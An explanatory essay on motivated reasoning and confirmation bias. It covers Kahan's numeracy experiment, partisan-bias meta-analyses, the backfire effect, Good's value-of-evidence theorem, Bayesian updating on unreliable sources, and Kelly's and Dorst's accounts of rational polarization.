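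### A table about skin cream

If people use reasoning to defend their opinions, those who reason best might be the most biased. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), using a problem that most people get wrong. Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream and had to say whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't.

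| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. The correct answer is that the cream made the rash worse, because a larger share of the people who did not use it got better. The cream seems to work if one notices only that 223 is the biggest number, or that it is about three times 75. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, with columns for whether crime went down or up. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half of the participants in each version, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

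People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem. On the gun problem, their answers depended on their politics, and *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* reports that the political divide was greater among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, to protect beliefs that matter to the groups they belong to.

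That conclusion has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, found that people tended to give answers that suited their politics, but did not find good evidence that numerical ability increased this tendency in the way the theory predicts. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four more studies that did not find the effect, including one by Michael Stagnaro and colleagues in 2023 that took account of objections to earlier replications. The evidence that people give politically slanted answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that numerical ability increases the slant.

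Even the original result would not show that people wanted to protect their opinions. Suppose a woman expects handgun bans to reduce crime. She has no reason to check the table if a quick look suggests that they do, but if it suggests that they don't, she may think she has misread it, work out the percentages and find the correct answer. Only someone good with numbers can do this, so surprise alone could make the answers of people with opposing views differ most among the most numerate.

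### Are conservatives more biased than liberals?

Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives are especially resistant to unwelcome information. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 Americans. In each, people judged otherwise identical information that favoured one political side or the other. Some experiments varied a study's findings, as Lord and colleagues had done. Others varied the source, as in a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, where Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more if they thought their own party supported it.

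The average correlation (*r*) between how favourably people judged information and how well it suited their politics was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The overall correlation of 0.245 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5, somewhat larger than the 0.36 that Hart and colleagues found for choosing what to read. The overall correlation may be too high, since the average was 0.27 in published experiments and 0.14 in unpublished ones.

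Single experiments can be misleading about which side is more biased. Ditto and colleagues calculated a bias of 0.35 for conservatives and 0.07 for liberals from the gun-control data of Kahan and colleagues. In another gun-control experiment, from 2009, liberals had a bias of 0.27 and conservatives a bias of −0.25, meaning that conservatives favored the study that went against them.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that the choice of experiments favoured a finding that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. Ditto, Clark and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered many of the main issues in American politics and gave both sides a similar opportunity to be biased. That supports the conclusion that the two sides are about equally biased on these tasks, but not in every area of life. More seriously, Baron and Jost also doubted that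 the experiments measured bias at all.

### A wish to be right or a different starting point?

People can doubt evidence that contradicts their beliefs without any wish to be right. If a thermometer reads 35°C in a snowy garden, anyone will suspect that it is broken, whether or not they like hot weather. For the same reason, someone who has believed for years that executions deter murder may doubt a study that finds otherwise, and that doubt may or may not be justified.

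Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that most experiments on political bias can't separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. An experimenter can randomly assign people to read one finding or the other, but can't randomly assign them to be Democrats or Republicans. The two groups want different things to be true, but they also believe different things about the world and trust different sources, and any of these differences could explain why they judge the same study differently.

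The problem is worse when an experiment changes the source. A voter who knows little about welfare policy can reasonably treat her party's support as a sign that a policy fits her values. Ditto and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by including only experiments that asked people to judge a particular study, policy or action, not just report a general attitude. They acknowledged that prior beliefs are very hard to rule out completely.

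Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argued that the evidence on climate change opinions fits two explanations equally well: people may reject unwelcome facts, or they may try to be accurate but disagree about what is credible. For example, a Republican who distrusts climate scientists may ignore their reports without feeling any need to defend himself, though his distrust may have come from disliking their conclusions.

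Researchers can test whether a study's result affects people's opinion of its methods by hiding the result from some participants. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) compared people who judged politically relevant research without knowing its findings with people who knew them, in four studies with 4,010 participants. An earlier dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), concluded that hiding results both exposes partisan bias and reduces it. The comparison can't by itself show why a result affects people's opinion of the methods, because an unexpected result gives them a reason to suspect the methods even if they have no preference.

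To separate the two causes, researchers need cases where people want one thing to be true but expect another. For example, someone who fears that a local factory causes cancer expects bad news but hopes for good news. If she judges a reassuring study favorably, her hopes are influencing her more than her expectations. Such cases are rarer in party politics, because people mostly believe that the policies they like also work.

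### Do corrections backfire?

For several years, many researchers thought that correcting a false belief could make people hold it more strongly, which became known as the backfire effect. The idea came largely from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues on which they thought it might appear. They found no correction that backfired, and people generally moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their side. The effect seems to be rare, if it exists at all. Vaccines may be one exception. Nyhan and his colleagues found in 2014, and again in 2015, that correcting a myth about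 vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to get vaccinated.

Belief in conspiracy theories should be hard to change, because believers often have an answer to any general objection. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The participants then had a short written conversation with an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, which generated arguments against those particular reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

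In follow-up experiments in 2025, the same researchers varied the model's instructions. The model persuaded people under most instructions, but not when it had to argue without facts and evidence. The same year, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that such conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines. These experiments suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to their own reasons.

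In 2026 Costello and others reported that when GPT-4o was told to argue for conspiracy theories, it could raise belief in them about as much as it could lower it when arguing against them. Telling the model to use only accurate information made the increase much smaller. People seem to respond to detailed evidence on subjects they know little about, but they can't always tell whether it is true.

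### Imagining the opposite result

In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston looked for a way to reduce biased assimilation. They used the two death-penalty studies again and told one group of students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. This instruction made no difference. They told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Those students did not rate the study that agreed with them more highly, and did not report that their views had become more extreme.

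The first instruction probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair, as Taber and Lodge's students may have when given similar advice. The second gave them something specific to do. A supporter of the death penalty who is about to dismiss a comparison of ten pairs of states as too small has to ask whether she would have objected to its size if she had liked the result.

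The students' own reports of change are no more reliable here than in 1979, but the ratings of quality don't have that problem. People dropped the bias when somebody pointed out how to check for it, which suggests that it is not always a determined defence. This result doesn't show whether the bias came from a wish or an expectation, because imagining the opposite result makes people set both aside.

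### Where dissonance fits

Biased assimilation looks much like the defence Festinger expected from people who can't avoid unwelcome information. His theory also offers a reason why they examine unwelcome arguments more closely than ones they agree with. Finding a flaw in an unwelcome argument removes a conflict, and they have no such reason to look for flaws in an argument they agree with, since finding one would create a conflict.

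But the same effort could come from surprise, and none of the main experiments on biased assimilation described above tested whether discomfort caused the bias. Edwards and Smith say in a footnote that their model does not explicitly include motivation, although a wish to undermine the argument might start the search. They also found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias, and Taber and Lodge found more bias among students with strong opinions. Dissonance theory would predict both findings, but people with strong feelings about an issue usually also have firmer beliefs about the facts.

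Festinger's idea of resistance to change may be more useful. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, opponents of the death penalty changed their belief about deterrence by a whole point, but their support for the death penalty by less than a quarter of a point. An opponent can accept that executions deter some murders and still think that the state has no right to kill, so the factual belief is easier to give up. The result fits the theory, but one would also expect it from someone whose objection was moral all along and who has no discomfort to relieve.

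The theory is less useful for explaining why people disagree in the first place, or why they trust different experts. Two people who have read different newspapers for twenty years may judge a new study in opposite ways, and each may calmly dismiss the other's evidence.

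## Is it ever reasonable to favour evidence that fits one's beliefs?

A car owner who dismisses a critical review of her car may be protecting her feelings, or she may have good reason to think the reviewer is wrong. To tell which, we need to know how someone who only wanted the truth would treat the same review. Roughly, such a person would never refuse evidence that took no money or effort to get, but she might well trust it less because it conflicted with what she already believed.

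### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose a car owner is 80% sure that her gearbox is sound and is deciding whether to keep or sell the car. Selling it is worth 0, while keeping it is worth 10 if the gearbox is sound and −20 if it is faulty. With no more evidence, keeping it has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4, so she keeps it.

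| Free inspection | What she does after a bad report | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 |
| Right 60% of the time | Keeps the car anyway | 4 |
| Right 75% of the time | Sells | 5 |
| Always right | Sells | 8 |

The 60% inspection is useless but harmless. Good's proof generalises this. Let f(j, k) be the expected value of option j if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

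Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Someone who waits to see the result before choosing can pick the best option for that result, instead of one option for all results. Waiting can't be worse, because she could still pick the same option every time, and it is better only if some result would change her choice.

In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, in which a horse has one probability of winning given only its jockey's name and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second figure if each is correct for its own evidence. Good answered that consulting what one already knows is also a free observation. His theorem therefore counts against leaving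 out awkward facts one already knows, as well as against refusing to look for new ones.

The theorem assumes that the evidence is "free", meaning that getting it has no drawbacks, not even distress. An owner who refuses an inspection because bad news would upset her is therefore not a counterexample. The theorem also assumes that she expects to respond sensibly to what she learns, and that looking won't change the facts her choice depends on. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee fails in strategic settings. For example, if a dealer knows that the owner has had her car inspected and she won't show him the report, he will assume the worst. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in its presuppositions.

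Reading takes time, so the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should read everything. It does imply that reading is valuable because it might change a decision. An owner who already plans to keep her car gains nothing for that decision from a review that is certain to praise it.

### Can knowledge justify ignoring the other side?

A puzzle that Saul Kripke devised, and Gilbert Harman published in 1973, seems to show that knowledge makes people dogmatic. If I know that my car is reliable, I know that any evidence against its reliability is misleading. It makes sense to ignore misleading evidence. So I can ignore whatever anyone says against the car.

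In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly quotes Charles Sanders Peirce's account of a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce admitted free trade was the true doctrine, and so could not wish to believe what was false.

Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Before reading the newspaper, Peirce may be entitled to think that any argument it contains against free trade is misleading. Once he has read a good one, he may no longer know that free trade is right, and then he has no basis for dismissing the argument.

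That solution works for someone who has read the newspaper, but the friend gave the advice beforehand, when Peirce's knowledge was still intact. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, argue that the standard solution deals with only a limited part of the puzzle. *Knowledge and Dogmatism* (2013) holds that knowledge never justifies anyone in ignoring evidence, however much they know.

Good's theorem gives a more practical answer, which is that someone who is 95% sure about free trade shouldn't expect evidence that takes no time or money to get to make her decisions worse. The friend's best point was that Peirce was no economist and might fall for a bad argument. But a reader who knows she is easily fooled can allow for that by changing her mind less. The theorem fails to apply to her only if she can't make that allowance.

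Kelly also objects that a dogmatist's opinion could depend on the order in which he gets his evidence. If he consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree, he believes the first and dismisses the second, even if he went to the first only because that office was closer to his home.

### A source that may be no better than a coin

Bayes' rule says how a piece of evidence should change a belief:

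P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

Here P(claim) is the probability one gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(evidence | claim) is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the owner is 90% sure her car is reliable, and she finds a website she has never used. She thinks it is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be no better than a coin toss. The table shows what she should expect in 1,000 such cases.

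| | Report says unreliable | Report says reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Car reliable, accurate site | 45 | 405 |
| Car reliable, coin-toss site | 225 | 225 |
| Car unreliable, accurate site | 45 | 5 |
| Car unreliable, coin-toss site | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 340 | 660 |

If the site gives the car a bad report, the site is accurate in 90 of the 340 cases, so her trust in it should fall from 0.50 to about 0.26. The car is reliable in 270 of them, so her belief that it is reliable should fall from 0.90 to about 0.79. A good report would raise her trust to about 0.62 and her belief to about 0.95. She is therefore right to trust a site less when its report contradicts her belief, but she should still adjust that belief towards the report.

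The figure of 0.79 already allows for the chance that the site is worthless. If she first lowered her trust to 0.26 and then used that lower figure to weigh the same report, she would wrongly count the distrust twice, and her belief would fall only to 0.85.

Distrust should also be reversible. Suppose the site publishes three more bad reports, each based on a new test. After all four reports, her belief should have fallen to about 0.44 and her trust should have risen back to 0.51, because a coin rarely lands the same way four times in a row.

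Bayes' rule also avoids the dogmatist's problem with order, which comes from never reconsidering the first source. If she starts with no opinion and two such sites disagree, the first report moves her belief to 0.70 and the second brings it back to 0.50. Her trust in both sites ends at about 0.40, whichever she read first.

In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled how this kind of reasoning affects the news. If readers judge a newspaper's quality partly by whether it confirms what they expect, a newspaper that wants a good reputation has a reason to slant its reports towards their beliefs. Readers can all be rational in this model and still end up less well informed. The incentive to slant weakens if readers can check the facts later.

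Jonathan Koehler found in 1993 that scientists, too, rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with their beliefs. His Bayesian analysis suggested that this might be defensible. The analysis supports giving surprising studies lower ratings, but not becoming surer of one's view after reading them.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People often examine unwelcome evidence more closely, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did in the 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. Kelly argues that this can be reasonable. He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false. In the other, his doubt makes him study the argument until he finds a real ambiguity in it. Only the first Cebes is a dogmatist,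 because the second can point to a flaw that would be just as serious if a believer in immortality had found it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick openly looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to believe in it. Kelly says that any real flaw Nozick found would still count against the argument, provided he didn't exaggerate its importance. So a flaw may be real even if dissonance made someone look for it.

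People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter may accept deterrence as the explanation and stop there, while an opponent thinks of a difference in policing. The figures support deterrence less strongly if something else could also explain them, so the two may reasonably draw different conclusions. Kelly compares this with science, where researchers spend far more effort on results that their theory can't explain than on results that it can.

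This seems to bring back the problem with order, because the belief a person forms first determines which evidence they examine more closely. Kelly replies that the two people no longer have the same evidence in the broad sense, since one of them knows about a rival explanation and the other doesn't. This reply preserves the principle that order shouldn't matter, but it also means an early opinion can shape what a person knows years later.

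He therefore adds the condition that people who know they search unevenly should be less confident in the beliefs that have benefited. He compares them to someone whose only source of information about a man called Leopold reports only the bad things about him. She can reasonably think badly of Leopold until she learns about the filtering, and then she has to adjust her opinion.

The adjustment can be large. Suppose an owner reads ten studies that support her view and ten that oppose it, and five in each set have a serious flaw. She reads the opposing studies closely and catches four of the five flawed ones, but she skims the supporting studies and catches only one.

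| | Agreeing studies | Opposing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed studies she catches | 1 | 4 |
| Studies that look sound to her | 9 | 6 |
| Studies that are sound | 5 | 5 |

She accepts as good nine studies that support her belief and six that oppose it, although the evidence is evenly balanced. Only five of the nine are sound, compared with five of the six, so if she allows for how she read them, she will give each opposing study she accepted more weight than each supporting one.

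*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) objects that Kelly's view commits him to calling uneven scrutiny a rational practice, and that he gets there by contrasting it with dogmatism. Almost any way of reading looks good compared with dogmatism. But Kelly treats how much effort to spend on an argument as a practical matter, which might depend on whether one has a plane to catch, and separates it from how confident one should be afterwards. His leniency towards people who don't know that they search unevenly is less convincing. He admits to mixed feelings about them, because they filter the evidence themselves, whereas in Leopold's case somebody else does it.

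### Can the same evidence drive rational people apart?

In the website example, two people with different beliefs about the car would both move towards the report. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that the same evidence can instead move people in opposite directions. They describe two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. According to *Polarization and disagreement*, people can also move apart when they differ only about how reliable their sources are.

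Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe they do. Bob puts these chances at 20% and 80%. They agree that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if most experts are right, but only a 50% chance if most experts are wrong, because the experts' bias affects the results. Alice and Bob then read one study on each side.

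The chance of getting those two results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. The conflicting results are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each think the experts disagree with them, so Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, while Bob's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

The 1979 experiment doesn't show that the students thought this way, and Jern and colleagues say only that we can't rule it out. Their model predicts that an opposing study will always weaken a supporter's belief at first, but supporters who read the opposing study second reported becoming slightly surer. There may also be little polarisation to explain, because Guess and Coppock found none when they compared randomly assigned groups.

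Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle designed to control what they assumed. A patient had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class was more likely and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the favoured class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The result pointing to the rare disease was probably a mistake, so participants should have become more confident in their first answer.

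When the team also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the two classes. Without that question, 40% of people in the first condition became less sure, and 20% of the control group became surer. Becoming less sure was the most common response to the tests that should have increased confidence. People can follow this kind of reasoning about a subject they don't care about, but many don't.

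### When people can see the change coming

The website example also shows that Bayes' rule cannot justify the owner in expecting the site to make her more confident on average, because if she could expect that, she should be more confident already. She has a 34% chance of a bad report, which would lower her belief to 0.79, and a 66% chance of a good one, which would raise it to 0.95. Her average belief afterwards is 0.90, the same as before.

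Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard. Most students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language and most at Harvard rejected it, so Cohen could have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that models such as Jern's can't show such predictable shifts to be rational, because each person in them must expect their opinion, on average, to stay the same.

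Dorst's own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves people reasonably unsure how they should respond to it. For example, a woman sees a word with letters missing, and there is an even chance that it has a solution. When there is one, she finds it half the time. If she finds it, she can be certain that there is one, but otherwise she can't tell whether she has missed something obvious.

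| In 100 puzzles | Number | Standard Bayesian confidence in a solution | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds the solution | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| She misses the solution | 25 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no solution | 50 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, a person judges whether there is a word to find in a set of letters. If there is one, a faint sense that the letters look like a word should raise her confidence, even though she can't be sure how much weight to give that sense. She is never less accurate than the standard Bayesian and is sometimes more accurate, yet her confidence rises on average.

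He tested this by letting coin tosses decide whether a puzzle had a solution. For some people, heads meant that the puzzle had a solution, and for others, tails did. After four puzzles, the first group's average confidence that a coin had landed heads was 57.7%, and the second group's was 36.3%. People who saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave weak but clear evidence, diverged much less. Ambiguity therefore seems to make people diverge, but the experiment can't show that they were right to do so.

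Dorst thinks looking for flaws in an argument is like looking for words. A flaw is obvious once found, but a failed search leaves doubt about whether there is one. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, so someone who wants to be accurate may keep choosing to examine those. Kelly's condition assumes that people who know their search is uneven can correct for it, but in Dorst's model their beliefs can still reasonably drift even when they know this.

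The argument has serious drawbacks. After enough puzzles, the woman becomes almost certain that more than half of a long run of fair coins landed heads, and she could have predicted that near-certainty before anyone tossed them. Dorst concedes that this violates his strictest standard for rational learning, under which she must expect each change in her beliefs to improve any decision. To allow it, he has to let her forget the letters after each puzzle, and he has to apply the standard only to questions she cares about. He also concedes that someone choosing a policy for life would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally, which gives a reader who understands the argument a good reason to do so.

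### Discounting or defending?

Some patterns of belief are irrational whatever one assumes about the source. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. A car owner does the same if praise makes her surer that her car is good, and criticism does too because she takes it as a sign that rival carmakers are paying the critics. Either response might be reasonable alone. But if every possible review would raise her confidence, she should have been more confident before reading any of them.

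Someone who doubts a website because it is probably careless should trust it more when independent tests keep giving the same answer as the site. If she finds a new objection each time, she is probably choosing objections to suit her conclusion. She should also ask, as some students in Lord's 1984 study did, whether she would raise the same objection if the website had given praise instead.

The most useful test of dissonance theory is whether a car buyer's preference for favourable reviews changes when her commitment changes but the evidence doesn't. Selling her old car tells her nothing about the new one's gearbox, so it shouldn't affect how good she thinks a critical review is. She may read fewer reviews once she can't return the new car, because they are less useful to her then, but praise is no more useful than criticism. Expecting critical reviews to be worse could explain why she skips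 them, but not why she would start skipping them once the purchase became final. Hart and colleagues' pooled results are mixed, as commitment was associated with a stronger preference for information that agrees with one's view, but irreversible decisions were not.
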